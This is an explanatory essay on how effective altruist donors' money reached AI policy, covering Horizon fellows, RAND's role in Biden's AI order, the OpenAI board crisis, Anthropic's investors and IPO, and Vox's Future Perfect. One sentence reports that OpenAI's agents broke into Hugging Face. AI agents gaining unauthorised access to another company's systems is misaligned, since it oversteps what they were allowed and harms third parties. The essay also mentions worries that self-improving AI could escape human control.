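Open Philanthropy funded the first class of fellows under its own name, recommending $2,869,940 in January 2022 for the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. That comes to about $191,000 for each of the 15 fellows, but the money also covered running costs and grants to some of the host organisations. Ten fellows went to think tanks and other nonprofits. The other five went to Senator Martin Heinrich's office, a Senate Commerce subcommittee, the Pentagon's policy office, the health department and the federal cybersecurity agency.

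Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the programme, had worked briefly as a contractor for OpenAI and then helped launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown think tank also funded mainly by Open Philanthropy. He said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that the idea for the fellowship came from hiring at the center. People who knew the technology had no policy experience and were risky to hire, so it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He had no legal entity to run a fellowship, and Open Philanthropy agreed to house it for a trial.

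After one round the programme became the Horizon Institute, which spent $2.66 million in its first year of independence. Open Philanthropy provided launch grants, and Zwetsloot looked for other donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a tally of tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave 39% of that, $11.8 million, in a single grant. Millions more came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money for wealthy clients and does not have to name them, so outsiders cannot work out the couple's exact share. Without the couple's money, Horizon would at least have been a much smaller organisation.

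### What Politico reported, and the objections

Bordelon's first article appeared in October 2023, when the Senate was holding meetings on how to regulate AI. He found that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed requiring companies to have a licence to build advanced AI, also had such a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for the two congressional committees most involved in writing AI rules.

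Lazzaro called this "covertly wielding influence", which goes too far. Open Philanthropy's grants database named the 2022 fellows and their hosts, and Horizon's website mentioned OpenAI in its biography of Blumenthal's fellow. But a bill does not list the people who worked on it or who paid them. A lobbyist or constituent who met one of these fellows would have had to look up the funding.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, objected to the policies she thought the network was promoting. A licence would require testing, security and lawyers that only a few companies could afford, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had ties to Open Philanthropy. "It concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further," she told Politico. She wanted policymakers to focus on privacy, misinformation and copyright instead.

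Her economic point is serious, and it would apply whoever had suggested licensing. Her explanation of the proposal's origin is weaker. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly asked for licensing that May at a Senate hearing Blumenthal chaired, so the senator didn't need a fellow to hear of it. Blumenthal's partner on the proposal, the Republican Josh Hawley, was not among the senators Politico named as hosts. The published accounts don't describe what Blumenthal's fellow did on the bill.

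Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected more simply that fellows should not draft laws or brief lawmakers on subjects in which their backers have an interest. He said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". Open Philanthropy is not part of the AI industry, though it committed in 2017 to donate $30 million to OpenAI. Stretton's rule would still apply, because a donor who badly wants AI regulated has an interest in the law even without making a profit. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic.

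Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. He said its founders had only "started the fellowship as consultants to Open Phil" until they could set up their own organisation, and he denied that the funder had a say in screening, training or placing fellows. His and Raji's words are taken from The New American, a right-wing magazine that quoted Politico at length. The magazine's own additions are unreliable. For example, it reports a $5.2 billion grant to the Center for AI Safety, which is more than Moskovitz and Tuna were known to have given to all causes combined by late 2025.

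Horizon said in its defence that it takes no policy positions and turns down donors who want particular policy outcomes. Zwetsloot mentioned fellows who audited AI tools for fairness, studied technology infrastructure in Africa and helped run the government's free Covid test programme. He chose those examples himself, but they don't fit the picture of a group sent to Washington to talk about extinction.

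There is good evidence that Open Philanthropy's money gave people access to the offices writing AI policy, but none that Open Philanthropy controlled them once they were there. Evidence of control might be an instruction from the funder to a fellow, a draft that a fellow sent back for approval, or an applicant whom Horizon rejected for their opinions. A Washington Examiner reporter looked into Horizon's influence two years after Bordelon and described nothing of this kind.

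Open Philanthropy could still affect policy without controlling anybody. It chose the subjects of the first fellowship, AI and biosecurity, which were also its two main concerns about global catastrophe. An office with a free biosecurity expert will probably do more on biosecurity. Fellows may also want their next job at a think tank partly funded by the same donors. Both effects would be very hard to measure.

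Offices had their own reasons to want the help. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment by a group that recommends charities to entrepreneurs, quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI. Founders Pledge interviewed several fellows, and all planned to stay in public service. But it was recommending Horizon to donors, and people Horizon had just helped into a job were likely to speak well of it.

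### The fellows paid for by AI companies

In December 2023 Bordelon reported on a second group of AI fellows in the Senate. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, which has sent scientists to Congress for decades, had recruited them with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. Two of them worked for Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows.

Stretton's objection applies more directly to this group. These companies sell AI or the chips that run it, and the fellows' offices were deciding how to regulate them. The science association stood between the companies and the fellows, much as Horizon stood between Open Philanthropy and its fellows. Anyone who thinks a respectable intermediary is protection enough in one case should accept it in the other, and anyone who finds it inadequate has two programmes to complain about. (Donors later used a similar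 model to place reporters in newsrooms.)

Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft also spent nearly $69 million in total on lobbying the federal government in 2022, according to Lazzaro. That is almost six times Good Ventures' largest recorded grant to Horizon. But lobbyists have to register and report their spending, and they visit lawmakers' offices only for short meetings, while fellows work there.

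### RAND and section 4

Jason Matheny became RAND's chief executive in 2022. He had run the intelligence agencies' research arm, founded the Georgetown think tank where Zwetsloot worked, and served in the Biden White House alongside Jeff Alstott, who followed him to RAND. Politico called both men "well-known effective altruists".

Open Philanthropy made two gifts to RAND in 2023. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* lists $5.5 million in April, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists $10.5 million in October. Matheny could spend both as he saw fit, and he put the money into a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China and a fund for research on emerging technology. These terms left Open Philanthropy with little formal control, but it had picked someone whose judgement it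 already trusted, and said his earlier work had impressed it.

On 30 October Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Section 4, on safety and security, required companies to tell the government when they were training very powerful models. They also had to report their safety tests, who held the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which are all a thief would need to copy it), and how they protected them from theft. GZERO Media's *Biden plays big brother for AI* adds that companies would have to disclose their computing power.

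Days before the executive order was signed, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed" a key executive action due the following week. Politico reported that Alstott and others had given the White House substantial written drafts, particularly for section 4. A RAND spokesperson said the think tank had supplied initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND contributed in both accounts, though they differ on how much it wrote. Neither account shows that the donor asked for the work, and the published descriptions of the two gifts don't mention an executive order.

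Some RAND employees worried, according to Politico, that Open Philanthropy's money might damage the think tank's reputation for objectivity. Matheny (2023) had told a Senate committee that March that RAND screens projects for conflicts of interest and discloses who funds its published research. These protections did not fully cover a draft sent to the White House, which is not published research. Readers of the finished order had no way of knowing which paragraphs began at RAND or who had been funding RAND.

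A RAND spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, defended the organisation in the Politico story by saying that advising governments is its job, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). Sella Nevo, who ran a research centre at RAND, complained to VentureBeat about Politico's "conspiratorial tone" and said RAND had given policymakers research for decades: "It is literally what we do." He said his centre had no direct part in the order, and pointed out that AI companies had promised the White House to protect their model weights months before RAND published its report on the subject. Those promises make it less likely that RAND invented that part of section 4, but they don't show who turned a voluntary promise into a duty to report.

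The day before Politico's story on RAND came out, the reporter who wrote VentureBeat's article had published a piece on why AI companies and think tanks were so worried about stolen weights. It quoted Anthropic's head of information security and two of the RAND report's authors. It did not mention that Open Philanthropy had helped pay for the report, that all five authors had strong connections to effective altruism, or that Anthropic's security head ran a book club for effective altruists interested in security. In the VentureBeat article, the reporter admitted not having noticed these connections. A policy expert had said that week that anyone not looking for the movement's influence was "missing the story".

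Nevo thought the connections were unsurprising, because until recently effective altruists were among the few people working on AI security, and anyone who had been in the field for long had probably met them. That is a fair explanation of the ties, but they also meant that a reporter could call three experts at two institutions and hear only from people in the same circle.

Open Philanthropy kept funding RAND after the publicity. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation* finds $39.3 million from Good Ventures in tax filings for 2023 and 2024, of which the two gifts that drew the publicity make up only $16 million. In those filings, Good Ventures accounts for nearly four-fifths of all grants to RAND since 2020. The tally leaves out government contracts, which bring in most of RAND's income, so RAND as a whole does not depend on Moskovitz and Tuna, though its work on AI may well do so. Good Ventures'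 *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* describes a $6 million gift in August 2024, all of which Matheny allocated to that centre.

### Checking Senator Cruz's letter

In September 2024 Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny demanding documents about RAND's role in the order (Cruz, 2024). The letter relies heavily on Politico's reporting and adds claims of its own. Some of them are right. Open Philanthropy did give RAND $16 million in the previous year and fund Horizon, and RAND did help with the order.

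Cruz's letter wrongly calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither company funded it. Most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna, and it had itself given a grant to OpenAI. Its real ties to the companies included Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic and the marriage of Holden Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy, to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Calling it a charitable arm presents a donor worried about AI as a front for companies that wanted to hinder their rivals.

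Cruz also described Matheny as one of five current members of the trust that helps to choose Anthropic's board. VentureBeat had reported that his term would end in December 2023, nine months before the letter. Whether or not he was still a member, he had sat on the trust while RAND's staff were drafting rules for companies like Anthropic. Although the trust's members had no financial stake in the company, his dual role was the most awkward conflict of interest in the affair.

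The letter says the order adopted all six recommendations in Alstott's *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), but does not list them or match them to the order's text. If this claim is correct, it is evidence of influence, though hardly of secret influence, since Alstott gave the advice publicly to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before Biden signed the order.

Cruz spent most of the letter arguing that the order was a plan to control what Americans could say, and he linked it to RAND's earlier research on disinformation for the Department of Homeland Security. As he described them, the reporting rules in section 4 required companies to hand over records of training and safety tests. A company could have complied without changing what its chatbot told people. Cruz did ask one good question, which was whether anyone at RAND had been paid by another organisation for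 their work there.

### How officials used the charge in 2025 and 2026

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the clearest result of RAND's access after less than 15 months. Two RAND researchers had warned in April 2024 that a new president could do this, and had suggested that Congress consider something more permanent.

The accusation outlasted the order, and in late 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* applied it to controls on selling advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists support. Two of Horizon's published profiles mentioned fellows who had worked on export controls, one for the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the other at the agency that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, had introduced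 a bill that would make chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

That silence proves nothing either way, and many Republicans with no ties to effective altruism want to keep chips from China. The Examiner also reported facts that weaken its headline. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had taken fellows too. Some fellows had published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI and against heavy regulation.

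The attacks grew much louder in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, said on Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, described groups linked to the movement as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher rules. Trump called the idea of AI taking over a hoax.

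A memo that circulated in the White House that month went further, claiming that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and naming Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the people who built the network. Amodei has repeatedly said he is not a member. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the memo's author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work in the White House. The midterm elections were a few weeks away, and sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy foil.

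The pipeline is partly real, though its funding doesn't determine whether the warnings are right. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes the attacks as a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before it could turn into law. If that was the aim, it doesn't seem to have worked. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. No fellowship programme is big enough to explain concern that widespread.

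The criticism had also changed. In 2023 Raji feared that the network would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition, while in 2026 Sacks said it would handicap the American industry. Two months before the Defense Department posted its slogan, Horizon had listed the department among the places where former fellows had gone on to full-time jobs.

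## Effective altruists at OpenAI and Anthropic

Deborah Raji has complained that licences for AI would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, and critics make a related argument about investors. Several of effective altruism's biggest donors bought early stakes in Anthropic, and these critics say the donors gain commercially when the public fears AI. Rules that keep out smaller rivals would make those stakes more valuable, and a company known for caution can use its reputation to win customers. Critics who accuse Anthropic's allies of paying for press coverage rely on the same reasoning. At OpenAI, where the movement's involvement began, Open Philanthropy donated its money and received no shares.

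### OpenAI and the removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million over three years, starting in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky got a board seat as part of the deal. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky left the board in 2021.

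On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. One was the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. VentureBeat noted that the other three, all outside directors, had connections to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and was a director of a Georgetown think tank that had received $100 million from it. Tasha McCauley had been on the board of the British charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora, sat on the board of Dustin Moskovitz's company Asana, which is a business tie and not evidence of belief. Toner and McCauley needed the votes of both D'Angelo and Sutskever to remove Altman.

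The board said it fired Altman because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples, and many people concluded that effective altruists had staged a coup to slow AI down. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said the directors had not fired him over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for OpenAI and reached a similar conclusion in March 2024, blaming a breakdown of trust. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

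Toner gave examples two months later, saying that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Safety was therefore part of the dispute because the directors said Altman had misled them about it. Toner and McCauley's views on AI may have made them less willing to forgive this, but a director without such views could also want to dismiss a chief executive for misleading the board.

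More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees soon threatened to leave for Microsoft, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in Altman's removal. Altman returned within five days. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, while D'Angelo kept his. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. It was the movement's second public disaster in a year, after the collapse of FTX.

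During the crisis the board also asked Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, according to The Information, a technology news site. Amodei turned down both. If he had accepted, Anthropic's shareholders might have gained a great deal from the board's decision.

### Anthropic's ties to the movement

The Amodeis and five colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. Former employees told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology, though some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism.

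Much of Anthropic's early money also came from people connected to effective altruism. Jaan Tallinn led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz joined it. Anthropic did not say how much each of them invested. Moskovitz also became a non-voting board observer.

Sam Bankman-Fried's companies supplied $500 million of a $580 million round that Anthropic announced in April 2022. *Anthropic's S-1*, an account of the company by the investment site Augment, puts the resulting stake at roughly 8%. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold about two-thirds of the shares in 2024 for a reported $884 million, and sold the rest later that year for around $450 million. The proceeds went towards repaying FTX's creditors.

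The closest personal tie is Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. He was running Open Philanthropy when she co-founded the company, and he joined Anthropic in January 2025. Joe Carlsmith, who had led the Open Philanthropy team that studied when advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be, joined in November 2025. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he would help design Claude's character.

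The movement also has ties to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, where RAND's Jason Matheny was once a trustee. The trust holds special stock that lets it elect a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. In early 2025 its three members were the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a former managing director of GiveWell, and the head of a charity that GiveWell had long supported.

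The trust is weaker than this suggests. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects it to take charge only once enough founders have left. He also thinks it looks like a sensible governance body, but not one chosen for expertise in AI safety.

In March 2025 WIRED asked Anthropic about effective altruism for a profile of the company. Daniela Amodei said she was no expert on it and did not identify with the label, which she thought was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee who was once married to William MacAskill, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that "it's not a theme of the organization".

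A post on the Effective Altruism Forum called it dishonest to suggest that Anthropic's ties to the movement were weak. It noted that Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign Giving What We Can's pledge and Askell the 67th, and that Amodei had written a guest post for GiveWell's blog. A reader added that Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky's wedding website had described them both as excited about effective altruism, though other readers thought it unfair to quote the site. Probably the best description came from an Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist. He thought the company was far closer to the movement than almost any other large company, but far less close than a real effective altruist organisation.

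Someone who signed a pledge in their twenties may have since changed their mind. But the two remarks left out ties that WIRED's readers would have wanted to know about, and WIRED itself reported the marriages.

### Who held shares when Anthropic went public

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and trading began the next day. The two biggest outside shareholders, Amazon and Google, had nothing to do with effective altruism. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) notes that their shares generally carry no votes. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, reports that the seven founders own much less than Amazon and Google but control 50.1% of shareholder votes, and that no venture capital firm has more than 5% of the company. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires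 minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports that employees' options and other stock were worth nearly $250 billion at the offer price.

The values below use share prices between $83 and $88, from the first few days of trading.

| Holder | Value of stake | Who gets the gains |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Google | about $316bn together | The two companies |
| Employees | nearly $250bn | The employees, who have pledged part of it |
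| Seven founders | about $142bn | The founders, who have pledged 80% |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | about $74bn | Charities, not yet chosen |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's former stake | billions | A nonprofit they have not named |
| Jaan Tallinn | unknown | unknown |
| FTX | nothing, sold in 2024 | FTX's creditors |

*One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times story reporting that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their shares to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from a sale. The couple's spokesman, Mike Levine, would not say which nonprofit, so outsiders cannot check who controls it or whether the money will go to AI safety or to bednets.

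*Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, a June 2026 story, names Tallinn among the early investors who could profit but does not say how much he owns. He has given to AI safety in the past, but that doesn't establish what he will do with any gains.

Donors can keep control of shares they give to charity. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Dario Amodei votes the Anthropic shares held by two charities.

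### How much may go to AI safety

People at Anthropic were discussing giving away their equity before it had gained most of its value. Vendrov (2026), writing from memory years later in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, says a recruiter asked him around late 2022 whether he would like to pledge to give away two-thirds of his equity. The recruiter said all the co-founders had done so.

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) compares three large pools of stock that had been promised by the time of the listing. The Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company before the offering. Anthropic owns the fund and has not said when it will start paying out. Employees have pledged about $23 billion, and Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. TechCrunch valued the fund, the employees' pledges and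 the match at $156 billion in total, based on an early first-day price of about $95 a share. Four days later, a fall in the share price had reduced that total by $12 billion.

The founders' pledge added $112 billion at the offer price, but it is the least certain part of the total. The prospectus calls the founders' promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided who will get the money or when. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November.

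None of these pools is reserved for AI safety. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) cites a rough estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the wealth of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving across all causes. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects around $40 billion. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that his projection assumed both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public.

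Even 5% of Ransohoff's $37 billion would give AI safety $1.85 billion a year, about as much as Manifund expects all the field's listed funders to give in 2026. The share could be much higher, since so many early employees joined because they were worried about AI, or lower, since the money could go to other causes. The philosopher Peter Singer hopes it will go to extreme poverty, and the head of a charity for wild animals told Pollard he expected "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July because it expected more money for global health.

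Stan sees a problem in where the money will come from. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a Coefficient grantee, as one of two outside investigators. If donors whose wealth is in AI stock come to pay for such work, funding for scrutiny of AI companies will shrink when AI shares fall. Researchers who hope for a grant from Anthropic's staff may also hesitate to criticise Anthropic, whether or not any donor would mind.

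### Do the shares explain the alarm?

Tallinn co-founded his research centre at Cambridge in 2012, and Open Philanthropy was funding work on AI six years before Anthropic existed, so the donors' concern about AI cannot have begun as a way to make their Anthropic shares more valuable. The shares could still have affected what the donors said and funded after 2021, such as which laws they favoured or how hard they were on Anthropic compared with its rivals.

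Giving up the profits answers the charge of greed but doesn't remove the incentive to raise Anthropic's value, because a nonprofit that owns its stock can do more good, by its own standards, if the price goes up. Shaya Zarkesh, who left Anthropic in the summer of 2026, describes a related problem in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). People who believe that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromises on safety. Zarkesh thinks the leaders sincerely care about the world, but writes that any decision that risked falling behind seemed to need a very strong justification. If that is right, the altruistic pressure to stay ahead is stronger than the selfish one.

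It is also unclear whether fear of AI makes Anthropic more valuable. The prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly, played down the danger and presented Anthropic as a normal company. This is weak evidence, because lawyers write prospectuses cautiously, but a company that thought fear sold shares would presumably have emphasized the danger more. Anthropic could, however, benefit from rules on AI if Raji is right about licensing, and this year it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

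The day before trading began, some of the harshest criticism of Anthropic came from the community that its donors had helped build. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It says Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" and has lobbied for self-serving regulation. Critics of effective altruism had made similar accusations for years. The statement concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The organisers also objected to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause on its own if necessary (Constantin, *‘Not a safe AI company’*, 2026).

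The Center for AI Safety led the effort and counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. Open Philanthropy had been one of the centre's major funders. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn and others, signed the statement against Anthropic, which Tallinn had backed. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Resolution, also signed, four months after Resolution won one of Coefficient's biggest grants. If the donors meant their grants to protect an investment, the grants did not stop people at organisations they had funded from publicly opposing the company.

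The signatories are a mixed group, however. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, a leading accelerationist (someone who wants AI developed quickly with few legal restraints). Some have commercial interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, an Anthropic competitor, and now runs another AI company. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has advised xAI for a token salary. If Moskovitz's former shares are treated as evidence of his motives, these ties are relevant too.

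Other critics had less to gain. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to "get everyone killed". Anthropic replied that it wants to show a company can build AI carefully and succeed, so that others have to compete on safety.

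These attacks show that the AI safety community is not a front for Anthropic. They are weaker evidence about the investors, who are different people. There is more direct evidence about Moskovitz, who told The New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and every other leading company should slow down. He called for this slowdown on the day the shares began trading, though it would probably cost the nonprofit that holds the couple's shares a lot of money. A sceptic could answer that Anthropic would keep its lead if everyone slowed down together, but its share price is based on expectations of very fast growth. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's business school, told Cameron that the valuation "assumes it wins at absolutely everything".

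## Vox's Future Perfect and writers who share the movement's views

James McClave, an early investor in Anthropic who works at the trading firm Jane Street, has also helped to pay for journalism about AI. He is a donor to Future Perfect, a section of the American news site Vox that looks at the world from an effective altruist viewpoint. Its two best-known writers, Dylan Matthews and Kelsey Piper, have both described themselves as effective altruists, and a firewall between donors and editors doesn't change what writers already believe.

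### How the section began

Future Perfect opened on 15 October 2018. The idea came from an argument Matthews used to have with Ezra Klein, later a co-founder of Vox, when both covered the Senate for the Washington Post. Matthews would ask whether a story was really important, and Klein would reply that if they covered what was, "we'd never write about anything but malaria". Piper, in *Future Perfect*, a talk to an effective altruism conference in October 2019, told this story and said that she, Matthews and Klein were all effective altruists. That was her description of Klein, not his own. Matthews has discussed how he came to think of himself as one on the podcast *Is Effective Altruism Right?*

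Matthews explained the need for Future Perfect in Nieman Lab's *Will Vox's new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018) by saying that traditional news sections neglected some very important subjects. They treated animal welfare, for instance, as a topic for animal rights people. The section started with three writers, a newsletter and a podcast. Its first articles included an interview with Bill Gates and a piece on epidemics by Ron Klain, who had run the Obama administration's response to Ebola. By August 2022 the team had grown to nine.

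In a forum post on launch day, *Vox has a new department, Future Perfect, covering the world* (2018), Piper told effective altruists that the section would use "an EA lens" but would not represent the movement. A year later she explained that effective altruists hadn't wanted readers to take a Vox section as their official voice, and that Vox had wanted a journalistic project, not one designed to publish whatever would do the most good.

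Piper compared Future Perfect to sports journalism, which assumes that its readers care about sport. The comparison is fair up to a point, since most sports writers love the game and readers worry only when one of them supports a team. In effective altruism, it is harder to separate caring about the cause from supporting particular organisations, because the organisations that study how to do good also recruit members and recommend where to donate. Piper recognised the problem and said that if GiveWell turned out to be "fraudulently buying yachts", Future Perfect would cover it in detail.

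Other parts of the same talk would make many editors uneasy. Piper had asked GiveWell how many donors mentioned Vox, to find out whether the section was doing any good. Those donors had given about $250,000 in 2018, though Future Perfect existed for only the last few months of that year. She found many of her stories on the movement's online forum, and she invited the audience to email her if an article seemed likely to do more harm than good. A political reporter who asked party members for that kind of advice would be expected to justify it. But Piper also said that Vox's priority was good journalism and that a story's effect was only one of many considerations.

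### Who has paid for it

The Rockefeller Foundation, which has no particular link to effective altruism, paid for Future Perfect's first year and then did not renew its grant. Piper said Future Perfect would probably refuse money directly from the Centre for Effective Altruism or Open Philanthropy, because readers "and possibly us" might no longer feel the writers could say what they thought. The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Future Perfect* lists the main donors up to 2023. The table also includes Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation.

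| Years | Donor | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | Rockefeller Foundation | $380,000 over 14 months |
| 2020 | James McClave | Early investor in Anthropic |
| 2020–2021 | Animal Charity Evaluators | Recommends animal charities to donors |
| 2021–2023 | BEMC Foundation | McClave's family foundation |
| 2022 | Building a Stronger Future | Bankman-Fried's family foundation, $200,000 |

According to *Biden-Backing Couple in AI and Crypto Donate Millions to Pro-Democrat Dark Money*, an online summary of political donations by McClave and his partner, the couple's foundation has given Future Perfect millions of dollars. That makes it a much bigger donor than Rockefeller or Bankman-Fried. The policy Piper described excluded the movement's largest grant-maker but not its most famous donor or an investor in an AI company.

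Vox (2026) says in its published guidelines that funding "doesn't dictate our reporting". It promises to disclose personal relationships, investments and relevant political activity "when editorially appropriate", and it tells staff not to donate to causes that could compromise their coverage. The last rule is awkward for a section like Future Perfect, where Matthews wrote about effective charities and had pledged a tenth of his income to such charities.

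Vox also promises to tell readers when it writes about a company with which it has a current grant or investment relationship. Read literally, this would not cover a story about Anthropic, because the donor is a shareholder in the company, not the company itself. Future Perfect has gone further and told readers of its Anthropic coverage about McClave's investment and his foundation's support.

### Bankman-Fried's grant

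In August 2022, Building a Stronger Future gave Future Perfect $200,000 for a reporting project, planned for 2023, on bottlenecks in technology and innovation. Matthews disclosed the grant that month in a long Vox article about the movement's new wealth. He put the disclosure in brackets, immediately after writing that Bankman-Fried was worth about $12.8 billion and planned to give nearly all of it away.

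Parts of that article are flattering. Matthews described Bankman-Fried as a vegan billionaire who drove a Corolla and slept on a bean bag chair. But he called Bankman-Fried's decision to spend $10 million trying to get an effective altruist elected to Congress in Oregon "a big optical blunder". He asked how a man lobbying Congress about crypto could expect anyone to believe he wanted nothing for his business. He also feared that a movement so dependent on a few very rich donors could collapse.

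Matthews worried about falling markets and clumsy politics, but he did not ask whether FTX's customers could get their money back. Hardly anyone else did either, and the libertarian magazine Reason pointed out that Bankman-Fried had enjoyed many gushing magazine profiles. Still, Matthews was closer to the movement than most of the people who wrote them.

After FTX collapsed, one critic of the movement's reliance on big donors cited a "fluff profile" of Bankman-Fried by Matthews as an example of the press that money can buy. The critic suspected that Vox's editors might have treated the piece differently if its subject had not been a donor, and that Bankman-Fried might have stopped giving if the coverage had turned against him, but did not think Matthews had faked his admiration.

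An effective altruist defending Matthews quoted a passage in which he called crypto "a completely useless asset class" that seriously harmed the environment. Matthews then disclosed the grant, said he was biting the hand that fed him, and called Bankman-Fried's efforts to sell crypto to ordinary people "morally questionable".

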